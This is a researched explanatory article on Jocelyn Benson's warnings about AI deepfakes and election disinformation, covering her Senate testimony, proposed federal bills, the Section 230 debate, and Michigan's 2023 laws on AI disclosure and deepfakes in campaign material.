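# Jocelyn Benson on AI deepfakes and election integrity

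## Benson's career and the powers of her office

Jocelyn Benson is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has been Michigan's secretary of state since January 2019 and becomes the state's governor on January 1, 2027. In Michigan, the secretary of state handles driver's licenses and vehicle registration and supervises elections. Her election role gives her views on artificial intelligence some weight outside the state. She was Michigan's chief election officer in 2024, the first presidential election after ChatGPT and similar tools reached the general public, and Michigan was one of the few states both parties thought they could win. Donald Trump carried it by 1.42 percentage points, after Joe Biden had carried it by 2.78 in 2020. Since 2023 Benson has warned the US Senate and others that people will use AI to deceive voters, and she has supported state laws on AI in campaign material.

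Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Misinformation is false information, whatever the motives of the person who passes it on. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive.

Suppose somebody clones a town clerk's voice and sends voters a recording in which the clerk seems to announce that a polling place has closed. The recording is both a deepfake and disinformation. The same lie in a text message is disinformation but not a deepfake, even if a chatbot wrote it. A voter who believes the message and forwards it is spreading misinformation, because the voter doesn't mean to deceive anyone. These differences matter for legislation because a law that covers only deepfakes wouldn't cover the text message.

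### From election law to the governor's office

Benson came to elections through civil rights work. After college she investigated hate groups for the Southern Poverty Law Center in Alabama, and from 2002 to 2004 she coordinated voting rights policy at the Civil Rights Project, a research center then at Harvard. She moved to Detroit to clerk for Damon Keith, a federal appeals judge, and joined the law faculty of Wayne State University there in 2005. Her official biography from the Michigan Secretary of State's office describes her as an expert on civil rights, education and election law.

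Benson published *State Secretaries of State* in March 2010. The book grew out of the 2000 presidential election, when Florida's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, certified George W. Bush's 537-vote win there while co-chairing his Florida campaign. Many Americans learned for the first time that a partisan official could hold such a post. Benson used legal analysis, case studies and interviews with serving secretaries to examine how they register voters, enforce voting laws and oversee elections. Her interest was largely practical. As Kirvan recounts in *Attack on voting rights threatens our very existence*, she wanted to set out the best practices of secretaries around the country. Kirvan adds that the book came well before Russian interference and Facebook became standard topics in American elections.

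She later told a group of journalists that she judged these officials by whether they were "making it easier to vote and harder to cheat," the National Press Foundation reported in *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson Explains Polling Place Protections* (2024). She said Democrats have a reputation for caring about the first and Republicans about the second, and that a good administrator does both. She gave voter identification as an example. Michigan identifies every voter before handing over a ballot, and it has expanded the list of accepted documents to include student and tribal IDs.

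In November 2010 Benson ran for the office she had just written about and lost to the Republican Ruth Johnson, 45 percent to 51. She went back to Wayne State, where she was dean of the law school from December 2012 to September 2016, and then ran a nonprofit that uses sports to improve race relations. She ran for the office again in 2018, beat Mary Treder Lang by about nine points, and became the first Democrat to hold it since 1995. In 2022 she won reelection by 14 points over Kristina Karamo, a Republican who had become prominent by claiming to have seen fraud during Detroit's 2020 vote count.

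Benson declined to run for the US Senate seat that came open in early 2023. In *Jocelyn Benson says she will not run for U.S. Senate next year*, Vaughn quotes her explanation that she wanted elections to prevail over "bad actors who continue to spread lies about our elections." A politician's stated reason warrants some skepticism, but this one shows what she considered the main problem of the 2024 election, some months before AI became a large part of how she described it.

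Term limits barred Benson from a third term as secretary of state. She entered the race for governor in January 2025, and on November 3, 2026 she defeated the Republican congressman John James by nearly 11 points, in what The Mining Journal's *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor's race* (2026) called a wave election. Democrats also took control of the whole legislature and will hold the state House 63–47 and the Senate 23–15, according to Schuster and Gibbons (2026) in *Jocelyn Benson says Democrats have 'mandate.' How she plans to lead Michigan*. The article also reports a warning from political observers that a friendly legislature will not simply approve whatever she sends it. She will be inaugurated on January 1, 2027. Garlin Gilchrist, the Democratic lieutenant governor, won the election to succeed her as secretary of state.

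### What a Michigan secretary of state can and cannot do

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* (1954) makes the secretary "the chief election officer of the state," with "supervisory control over local election officials" as they carry out their duties. Under the same act, the secretary issues rules and instructions, advises and directs local officials on how to conduct elections properly, and supplies every precinct with a manual before each state primary and election. The manual covers matters such as how to help a voter cast a ballot and how to handle a challenge to someone's right to vote.

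Local clerks are responsible for running Michigan's elections, and the secretary of state supervises them, according to All Voting is Local's *The Michigan Clerks' Bill of Rights* (2026). Michigan is one of eight states that administer elections at the local level. The State of Michigan's *Election Officials' Manual* counts 83 county clerks and 280 city clerks. The Michigan Municipal League's *Elections* page adds 1,240 township clerks and calls the system the most decentralized in the nation. Together there are 1,520 city and township jurisdictions, or 1,521 by the League's count, which includes one more city. County clerks train precinct workers and review petitions for local office. City and township clerks deal with voters directly and compare the signature on an absentee ballot envelope with the one on file.

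The courts partly decide how far that supervision goes. Before the 2020 election, Benson's office told clerks handling absentee ballots to start by presuming that a voter's signature was genuine. In March 2021 Christopher Murray, a judge of the state's Court of Claims, held the guidance invalid because Benson had issued what amounted to a rule without going through the formal rulemaking process. He did not find that its content broke election law. A secretary can therefore instruct 1,520 clerks quickly, but an instruction that works like a regulation may not survive a lawsuit unless it goes through the slower formal process.

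Benson has more freedom in how she communicates with voters. Her department answers questions, publishes election information and corrects false claims. In 2020 she went much further and mailed absentee ballot applications to all 7.7 million registered voters, and the courts upheld her authority to do so.

The department's Bureau of Elections also administers the state's Campaign Finance Act, according to an overview from the Michigan Secretary of State's office, while county clerks collect local candidates' spending reports. Anyone who thinks a campaign has broken the act can file a complaint with the department. If the complaint looks sound, officials first try to settle the matter by agreement. If that fails, they can seek a civil fine or refer the case to the attorney general. The act covers state and local campaigns, while complaints about the finances of candidates for president or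 Congress go to the Federal Election Commission.

As secretary of state, Benson has no vote on legislation, so she has to persuade the legislature to pass any new law she wants and the governor to sign it. Her record of doing so is mixed. In 2021 she proposed a package of ethics measures that would have opened the governor's and legislators' records to public requests, required financial disclosures from elected officials and tightened campaign finance rules. Two years later she was still criticizing lawmakers for inaction and describing the state's lobbying and campaign finance laws as "far, far behind" those of other states. As governor she will be able to sign or veto bills but will no longer directly supervise elections.

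Benson also does not prosecute anyone. The state attorney general and each county's elected prosecutor do that, or the US Justice Department where someone has broken federal law. If a person threatens a clerk or sends voters a fraudulent recording, Benson's department can gather facts, warn the public and give what it knows to a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges.

Benson has no regulatory power over social media platforms or the companies that build AI systems. The platforms write their own rules on what users may post, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from most lawsuits over those posts. Congress would have to change that protection. A secretary of state can ask a company to take down a false post about a polling place, but the company can refuse.

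Bipartisan boards of canvassers, not the secretary, certify election results. This mattered more than usual in 2026, because Benson was both the state's chief election officer and a candidate at the top of the ballot. Boards in all 83 counties reviewed and certified their totals, and the state board, with two Republicans and two Democrats, gave final approval on November 23, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's announcement, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026). Precinct audits and a hand count of randomly chosen batches of ballots were to follow. The state board's vote was unanimous, although some members of the public questioned the integrity of the election, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies midterm election results* (2026).

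Benson has sometimes interpreted her powers narrowly. In 2023, when activists wanted secretaries of state to keep Trump off the ballot because of his part in the attack on the US Capitol, she argued in *The Washington Post* that the decision belonged to the courts and that no secretary should make it alone.

### The 2020 election

The disputes over Benson's handling of the 2020 election began that spring, early in the pandemic, when she announced the mailing of absentee ballot applications. Trump called her a "rogue Secretary of State" and threatened to withhold federal money from Michigan, but later withdrew the threat. Some Republican legislators also objected, arguing that the mailing could create more opportunities for fraud.

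Michigan voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to let anyone vote absentee without giving a reason, and a very large number did so during the pandemic. Many states let clerks open and prepare absentee ballots well ahead of Election Day. According to the State of Michigan's voting website, Michigan in 2020 allowed only limited preparation, and only in its more populous communities. Absentee ballots leaned heavily toward Biden and took longer to count, so Trump led in the early totals and lost the lead as the big cities reported. This shift was not improper, but it could easily look wrong to someone who went to bed with Trump ahead. The state now lists preventing misinformation and conspiracy theories as one reason for processing ballots early.

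Trump and his allies said that fraud had cost him the state. They claimed that people had cast ballots in the names of the dead, which the state auditor's review discredited. In Antrim County, a Republican area in the north, the clerk's office made a mistake in setting up its equipment, and the first unofficial totals showed Biden ahead. The county soon corrected them, but the story spread that voting machines had switched votes from Trump to Biden. A hand count of the county's paper ballots in December changed the corrected margin by 12 votes. In 2021 a Republican-led state Senate committee investigated the election and found no evidence of widespread or systematic fraud.

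Officials who could delay or block an official result came under pressure. In Wayne County, which contains Detroit, the two Republican canvassers first voted against certification and then for it. Trump called them that evening, and the next day they tried to rescind their votes to certify. He also invited the Republican leaders of the legislature to the White House, and they said afterward that they had learned nothing that would change the outcome. On November 23, the state board certified Biden's win 3–0, with one Republican abstaining.

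In early December, after certification, a crowd of Trump supporters, some reportedly armed, gathered outside Benson's home at night, chanting and demanding that she overturn the result, which she had no legal power to do. Police made no arrests and said nobody had broken the law. Benson said in December 2022 that the threats had never stopped, and in October 2023 a court sentenced a Detroit man to 15 months' probation for threatening to kill her and Governor Gretchen Whitmer. Benson has also said, and Trump denies, that he suggested after the election that she should be tried for treason and perhaps executed.

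Her stand over the 2020 result made her a national figure, as the Associated Press noted in *Democrat Jocelyn Benson wins election for governor in Michigan* (2026). It also seems to have changed her idea of an attack on an election. Before 2020, American worry about election security centered on foreign hackers and vulnerable equipment, and Benson had set up an Election Security Commission in her first year. In Michigan, however, nobody altered the tally. The harm fell on voters who came to believe that someone had stolen their election, and on officials who had to do their jobs under threat from some of those voters.

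Federal prosecutors investigating the effort to overturn the election interviewed Benson for several hours in March 2023. The part she described publicly was their interest in how misinformation and threats had affected election workers' lives. In July 2024 she told journalists at the National Press Foundation about bulletproof glass, de-escalation training and a kind of panic button for polling places, and about a new state law that made it a crime to threaten an election official at work.

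This is the background to her view that attacks on elections aim at people more than at voting machines, though the link is partly an inference from the order of events. There is also a practical argument for the view. Michigan votes on paper, so if a machine miscounts, officials can count the ballots by hand, as they did in Antrim County. They have no similar remedy when a false message keeps a voter home or threats lead a clerk to resign.

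## Her warnings to the US Senate, 2023 and 2024

On October 26, 2023, Benson told an online briefing for nearly 500 state and local officials that the adversaries of American democracy want "chaos, confusion, and fear," according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *Elections in the AI Era*. She said confusion makes voters disengage, chaos persuades people that democracy isn't working, and fear makes them think something bad will happen if they vote. She thought Russia, Iran and China had more reason to interfere than in earlier years because the 2024 result would affect the war in Ukraine.

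A county commissioner from a very rural area asked how AI could matter where voting didn't depend on the internet. Benson answered that foreign adversaries had not really gone after election hardware and were most likely to target voters and election workers. Someone could falsely report violence or a closed polling place on Election Day, in a state where a few precincts might decide the presidency.

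Benson was less sure about remedies. She wanted a label on any political message that used AI, even if a synthetic voice was reading words a candidate had written. But when asked how heavy the penalties for deceptive deepfakes should be, she asked anyone who had worked that out to let her know.

### The AI Insight Forum

Two weeks later Benson took these concerns to the Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was holding a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from invited experts. The fifth, on November 8, covered elections and democracy. Schumer divided the morning into two one-hour discussions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, led the one on risks, and he and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the one on how AI might improve democratic institutions. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat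 and the fourth senator behind the series, could not attend.

Benson represented the nation's secretaries of state, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023), but she did not claim that the other secretaries had endorsed her proposals. Her written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (Benson, 2023), concentrated on five problems for the people who run elections and left aside candidate impersonation and campaign advertising, which earlier forums had touched on.

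She began with hyperlocal disinformation, meaning false claims about a particular polling place or neighborhood. Polling place addresses are public, so someone can use AI to write a different believable message for each precinct and send them in bulk. One voter might get a text about long lines at his precinct, while another sees a post claiming that flooding has moved her polling place. Such lies predate AI, but Benson argued that AI makes them easy to produce in volume and that a message naming the voter's actual polling place is more likely to work. Federal law already makes some interference with voting a crime, and she asked the Senate to consider longer sentences for people who use AI to commit it. Longer sentences might deter some people, but they depend on catching the sender and come too late to help a voter who has stayed home.

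Benson was also concerned about voters who speak languages other than English. Foreign influence campaigns once needed fluent writers to sound credible in several languages. Language models and multilingual speech models make those writers much less necessary, and Benson expected fact-checkers to miss much of what the models produce. She asked senators to press the platforms for "unequivocal commitments" that their protections work equally well in every language. She also wanted Meta to explain why its voter suppression policies did not cover WhatsApp, which is popular in many of these voters' communities and lets a user message hundreds of people at once. She did not address the fact that Meta can't scan WhatsApp messages as it scans Facebook posts, because they are encrypted.

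She also feared that AI would add to the harassment of election workers. Someone who wants to intimidate a clerk no longer has to write each message, and can produce enough inflammatory material to confuse voters or provoke violence. Local officials and volunteers have little money for security. Benson asked for laws to deter threats, mass harassment and doxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address).

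In list maintenance, the removal of ineligible people from the voter rolls, Benson described a danger from officials and activists as much as from foreign enemies. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to keep their rolls accurate. She warned that "over-eager jurisdictions," partisan legislatures or outside groups might use AI to go further than the act allows. A model trained on past removals that fell too heavily on students or people without stable housing may flag more people in those groups. She urged Congress to specify how officials may and may not use AI for list maintenance, rather than leave the question to the courts in an election year.

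Benson finished by warning about cyberattacks. She wrote that attackers were using AI to find weaknesses in code and write more convincing phishing emails, and that ransomware could freeze an unprepared state's systems. She argued that states need federal money because a state agency cannot match the resources of attackers backed by a nation.

She conceded that AI might expand access to elections and make them more secure in the long term, but she said so in only one sentence and gave no examples.

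Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, covered more topics than Benson in *AI Insight Forum* (Norden, 2023). He started with candidate deepfakes, which Benson had left out, citing cases in Chicago and Slovakia, and asked Congress to require labels on misleading AI material in paid political advertising. He also raised the "liar's dividend," the chance for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. He called for federal standards for election offices' own use of AI in tasks such as comparing signatures and answering voters' questions, a subject Benson hardly discussed apart from list maintenance.

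Benson and Norden largely agreed on voting procedures. Norden imagined fabricated disasters at polling places and activists using AI to file mass challenges to other people's registrations. His remedy for false voting information went further than hers: he wanted Congress to outlaw knowingly lying about how, when or where to vote to keep people from voting, while Benson proposed heavier punishment for existing crimes. Her narrower focus makes sense for a secretary of state, who can correct a false polling place address with authority but has much less standing to correct an attack ad.

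Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that the meeting was meant to improve understanding of the problem, not to reach a single solution.

### Her claim about Section 230

Benson told senators in writing to leave technology companies "under no illusion" that Section 230 shields them when their own AI models produce harmful content.

Her reading follows from the law's wording. The Congressional Research Service explains that Section 230 gives immunity for publishing another person's content online. When a user posts a false polling place address on Facebook, the user supplied the information, but if a company's chatbot invents the address, it is hard to name anyone other than the company who did. As an example, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, later said she had asked ChatGPT where voters at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, should go, and it gave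 her an address that didn't exist.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, side with Benson. Cox, a former Republican congressman, said in 2023 that the law would be no defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content, as Reason recounts. Wyden, a Democratic senator, said at a February 2026 event that it should not protect AI companies over content they generate, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A panelist at the event named Miers objected to a blanket rule, because AI also ranks, sorts and edits other people's material, and the law has traditionally protected those activities. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, tried in 2023 to amend the statute to exclude generative AI, Fortune (2025) reported, and two years later no court had definitively settled the matter.

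A federal judge in California came close to Benson's view in March 2026. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge ruled on the same day in two lawsuits over scam investment ads on Meta's platforms. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, but accepted it in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, because a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims.

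The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that lower courts have reached different conclusions about generative AI, and it expected more rulings soon. Benson had therefore presented her position as settled law when it is still only a strong argument. Even if she is right, a company that loses its immunity isn't automatically liable, as *Bouck* illustrates. If a chatbot sent a voter to the wrong address, the voter would still need some other law to sue under.

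### The Rules Committee hearing

Benson returned to the Senate on March 12, 2024, to testify before the Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired. By then, voters in New Hampshire had received robocalls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote. The calls went out shortly before the state's presidential primary in January, and its Republican attorney general was still investigating them. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to arranging the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state charges in June 2025.

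The call was a deepfake of a candidate, a kind Benson had set aside in November, but it was meant to keep people from voting, which was the danger she had stressed. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent from the people they call to use them. Benson (2024), in *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State*, welcomed the ruling as a ban and asked senators to do more. The ruling applies only to voices, so it does not cover the false social media post in her example.

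She repeated her warnings about local falsehoods, minority languages and cyberattacks almost word for word, and added that Michigan had since passed its own laws on AI in campaign material. She discussed threats at greater length and named three Michigan election officials who had received them, though she did not say that AI had played any part. She asked Congress to make it a federal crime to threaten an election official, as Michigan had done at state level. She also wanted the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to be more aggressive in finding threats and warning local officials.

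Her written testimony no longer mentioned Section 230 or list maintenance. Other witnesses discussed the voter rolls, according to the official transcript, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Administration of Upcoming Elections* (2024). Janai Nelson of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said activists in Georgia were using AI to file frivolous mass challenges, and named a program called Eagle AI. Wes Allen, Alabama's secretary of state, by contrast, wanted Congress to shorten the four years he had to wait before removing voters who appeared to have moved. His office had compared records and found 109,709 voters who had probably left the state. Benson did not object to comparing records as such, and she praised ERIC, a partnership through which Michigan and other states share data to keep their rolls accurate.

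Benson told the committee that foreign interference would not come through damage to election infrastructure, because states have paper ballots and audits. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican, replied that officials still worried about websites, registration databases and poll books. Benson's request for cybersecurity money somewhat supports Fischer's point, since the paper ballots that protect the count would not help much if ransomware froze the registration system on election morning.

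### The bill she asked for

Benson told the senators, "Please pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act." Klobuchar, Hawley, Delaware Democrat Chris Coons and Maine Republican Susan Collins had introduced the bill six months earlier (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*, 2023).

The bill would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Under the later version, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), material is deceptive if it would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone said or did something they did not, or give that person a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original. Satire and parody are exempt, as are news organizations that make their doubts about the material clear.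 A candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and could sue for damages, but would need "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

A law like this would probably have covered the Biden robocall, but not most of what Benson was warning about. It leaves out text messages, and a fake picture of a flooded polling place needn't involve a candidate at all. Only federal candidates can sue under it, so it would not help a misled voter or a clerk whose voice was cloned. Benson acknowledged whom the bill protected when she told the senators that it would help "you, as federal candidates." But the bill had Republican sponsors, which may be why she chose it.

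### What became of her requests

The Rules Committee approved the bill 9–2 on May 15, 2024, with six Republicans absent, MeriTalk reported. It also approved, by the same vote, a companion bill requiring a disclaimer on political ads made substantially with AI. A third bill, on voluntary AI guidelines for election offices, passed 11–0, according to Roll Call (2024).

On July 31, less than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the deepfake bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Fischer blocked it, calling the bill overly broad and a threat to protected speech, as the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024) shows. None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended.

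Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake bill on March 31, 2025, with Hawley, Coons, Collins and the Colorado Democrat Michael Bennet. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Rules Committee. In July 2026 two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, reintroduced a separate ban on using AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates, the news agency IANS reported in *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

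The U.S. Senate's *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), from June 2026, matches Benson's 2023 statement more closely. It would ban false AI-generated content about when, where or how to vote if the distributor means to stop someone from voting. It would also ban deepfakes of election workers and forbid states from removing voters from the rolls without adequate, verified information. All five sponsors are Democrats, whereas the narrower bill has Republican support.

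In the 2023 argument over voter rolls, Benson looked to Congress to restrain states and outside groups. By June 2026, the sponsors were trying to restrain the federal government as well. At least 25 states had handed over their rolls to be checked against a Homeland Security database that the sponsors consider full of errors, according to *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*, from the Office of Senator Padilla.

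Congress did act on other kinds of deepfake. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would make platforms remove unauthorized deepfakes of a person, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). But Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* reported that in August there was still no federal baseline for election deepfakes, while around 29 states had their own laws.

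Benson was at first more successful in seeking funding. Before she testified in March 2024, the federal Election Assistance Commission had voted unanimously to let officials spend existing federal funds on countering AI-generated disinformation. But Congress reduced new election security grants from $75 million for 2023 to $55 million for 2024 and $15 million for 2025. In early 2025, CISA also cut back its election work, which she had asked it to expand.

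DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats in Congress pressed social media and AI companies in October 2026 to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information and deceptive AI content.

Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and were on course to take the House. That improves the chances of hearings more than of new laws, because President Trump keeps his veto and most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate (Rijo, *Democrats win Congress*, 2026). Any election deepfake bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

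## Michigan's laws on AI in campaign material, 2023 to 2026

Michigan's legislature moved much faster than Congress. Lawmakers introduced five bills on AI in campaign material on October 12, 2023, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed four of them on November 30. The four became Public Acts 263 to 266 and took effect on February 13, 2024, two weeks before the state's presidential primary, according to the League of Women Voters of Michigan's *Election Bills Passed in the Michigan Legislature and Signed by the Governor*. Act 263 permits AI in political advertising but requires a notice disclosing its use. Act 265 makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes shortly before an election. Act 264 defines artificial intelligence, and Act 266 adds repeat deepfake offenses to the state's sentencing guidelines.

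Penelope Tsernoglou, an East Lansing Democrat who chaired the House Elections Committee, sponsored the two main bills. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar, sponsored the bill defining artificial intelligence. At the committee's hearing, the sponsors played a fake recording of President Biden congratulating Tsernoglou, which she said had taken three minutes to make, according to States Newsroom's *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political ads* (2023). The committee approved the bills 6–0, and two Republicans declined to vote. A representative of several conservative groups registered opposition but did not speak. The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023) lists concerns about the penalties and about how to target only bad actors, but no arguments against the bills from the hearing.

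Benson supported the bills publicly. She told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that October that "we" were drawing on Minnesota and other states to develop two policies, which suggests that her staff had some part in the drafting. Erin Schor, legislative policy director at Benson's Michigan Department of State, testified for the bills and compared the new notices to the "paid for by" lines already on political advertisements. In Washington that November, Benson urged US senators to lobby lawmakers in their own states for similar laws, according to Gander Newsroom's *Michigan to join effort to regulate deepfake political ads* (2023).

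### What the two main laws require

The disclosure law is section 169.259 of Michigan's compiled laws, in the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*. It applies to a "qualified political advertisement," meaning a paid advertisement about a candidate, election or ballot question that contains images, audio or video made wholly or substantially with AI. Whoever creates the advertisement, or first publishes or distributes it, must include a clear statement that AI generated it. In a video with sound, the statement must stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. The video must also include a spoken statement lasting at least three seconds at the beginning or end.

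The notice requirement applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone, so an AI-made picture of a sunset behind a candidate needs a notice just as a deepfake does. Elias Law Group's *Michigan Introduces Disclaimer Requirements on Political Ads Using AI* called Michigan the first state to regulate AI in political advertising this broadly. The law exempts satire and parody, stations paid to broadcast the advertisements, and websites or periodicals that give advertisers a written policy requiring the notice.

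A first violation carries a civil fine of up to $250, and each later one up to $1,000. Every undisclosed advertisement counts as a separate violation. A campaign that ran ten would owe at most $9,250, which is small compared with the cost of a television campaign. That maximum assumes the nine ads after the first count as repeat violations. If officials treated all ten as first violations, the maximum would be $2,500.

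The deepfake law, section 168.932f, is part of the state's election law and carries criminal penalties. It covers only "materially deceptive media," which the Michigan Legislature defined as AI-made images, audio or video that falsely show a person saying or doing something and that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. An edit made without AI falls outside the definition, however convincing. Unlike the disclosure law, this one applies whether or not anyone paid to spread the material.

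Distribution is a crime only within 90 days before an election, and only if the distributor knows that the depiction is false. The distributor must also intend to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and to change how people vote by making them believe the fake is real. Both results must be reasonably likely. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A second offense within five years of a conviction is a felony, with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

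A distributor can avoid all this by adding a disclaimer that the material is manipulated and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. If the maker altered an existing recording, the video must also direct viewers to the original.

These requirements differ enough that a campaign that knows only the first law could fail to comply. Suppose a candidate for mayor buys a 30-second online video six weeks before the election. His staff have used AI to alter a real recording of his opponent at a council meeting so that she appears to promise to close the fire station. She never said this, and they want voters to believe she did. For the last four seconds, the video displays a statement in large letters that AI generated the advertisement, and a voice reads it aloud.

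That notice meets the disclosure law but not the deepfake law's exception. It is missing for the first 26 seconds, and it mentions AI without telling viewers that the woman never made the promise. The video also gives no source for the original recording. The candidate could argue that a reasonable viewer who saw the notice would not have believed the speech, but he would be arguing it as a criminal defendant.

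A caption that met only the deepfake law could still fail the disclosure law, because the deepfake law's model wording refers to "technical means" and does not mention AI. One campaign in 2026 used both laws' statements to comply with both. Bridge Michigan reported that a June advertisement for Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor, ended with an AI version of Attorney General Dana Nessel reading the two statements one after the other.

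The opponent in the example would have trouble getting the video taken down in time. The deepfake law lets the attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate or a voters' organization ask a court for a permanent injunction, but it forbids preliminary injunctions, the temporary orders that courts can issue while a case is pending. She would first have to win the case, with clear and convincing evidence that the distributor knew the video was false, and the election could easily be over by then.

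### False information about voting

Benson had asked for more than this at the October 2023 briefing, including criminal penalties for people who use AI to deceive voters about how or when to vote, or about whether an election is going ahead. When the House passed the bills on November 1, she said the bills would punish people who use AI "to intentionally deceive Michigan voters about elections," according to the Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson statement on House passage of legislation to improve election security* (2023).

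The deepfake law is narrower than Benson described. It covers only false depictions of a person, and the distributor must mean to harm a candidate. It doesn't cover a text message about an invented three-hour line at a polling place, the kind of hyperlocal disinformation she described to the Senate a week later, because the message depicts nobody. A message in a clerk's cloned voice does depict someone, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the sender meant to harm a candidate.

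The disclosure law doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only paid advertisements and some recorded phone calls. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5141* (2023), Act 263 requires an AI notice on recorded calls only if they expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question. A call giving the wrong election date would not need one.

An early version of the disclosure bill would have required a notice on any communication that referred to an election and was made partly with AI, whether or not anyone had paid for it. The House narrowed this requirement to pictures, audio and video, and the final act dropped it. The early version was the closest the legislature came to Benson's idea of a label on every political use of AI, although a person sending out false polling information would have been unlikely to attach one.

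House Bill 5142, the one bill in the package that did not become law, dealt with sentencing for campaigns that repeatedly failed to disclose their use of AI. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Campaigns; Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the disclosure bill that the House passed provided for up to 93 days in jail and made a third offense a felony with up to two years in prison. House Bill 5142 would have added that felony to the sentencing guidelines. The final law replaced the jail terms with civil fines, so there was no longer a felony to add.

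An older Michigan law covers part of what Benson wanted. In October 2020 Nessel charged Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, two conservative activists, over robocalls aimed at Black voters in Detroit. The calls allegedly claimed that voting by mail would put people's details in a database that police would use to find those with outstanding warrants. The prosecution relied on a general ban on corruptly deterring voters, which applies whatever technology is used. In 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court interpreted that ban to cover intentionally false statements about voting requirements or procedures made to deter or influence a voter. In June 2025 the court declined to hear a further appeal, and Nessel said she looked forward to a trial, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Michigan Supreme Court declines to hear appeal* (2025).

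A prosecutor could therefore probably use the older law against someone who sends voters an AI-written message with a false election date or polling place. A false claim about a long line at the polls would be harder to prosecute, because a long wait is arguably neither a requirement nor a procedure.

### Complaints and deepfakes in 2026

Department of State officials told Bridge Michigan that by July 2026, nearly two and a half years after the disclosure law took effect, the department had received one complaint about undisclosed AI in an advertisement. It came from a supporter of Bridget Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine who was seeking the Democratic nomination in Michigan's 7th Congressional District. Michigan Values PAC had spent $365,000 on cable advertisements attacking Brink, and one appeared to show Donald Trump holding a folder with her picture in it. The supporter complained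 that AI had produced the scene and that the advertisement did not disclose this.

The PAC denied using AI. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) reported that the outlet's journalists had run the video through two detection tools. One rated it likely to be human-made, and the other detected no strong signs of AI. Such tools make mistakes, but the picture alone is little evidence of AI use, because an editor can put a photograph on a folder with ordinary software. In July the department was still reviewing the complaint. Even the maximum fine for ten violations, $9,250, would have been about 2.5 percent of what the PAC spent.

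The official count seems too low. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Complaint claims Michigan city misled voters with AI images of fantasy projects* describes another complaint under the same section, from Sterling Heights city council member Henry Yanez. He accused the city of using AI pictures of grand buildings to win votes for a local tax that would pay for projects including a $10 million pickleball center. The city asked the department to dismiss the complaint, saying it had sent residents neutral information, not a political advertisement.

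The Brink case also raised the question of whether the disclosure law applies to federal races. Sam May, the department's press secretary, said the Campaign Finance Act's definition of "candidate" excludes people running for federal office, and the department was not applying the law to them. It had not decided whether the law covers groups that spend money on federal races, such as the PAC.

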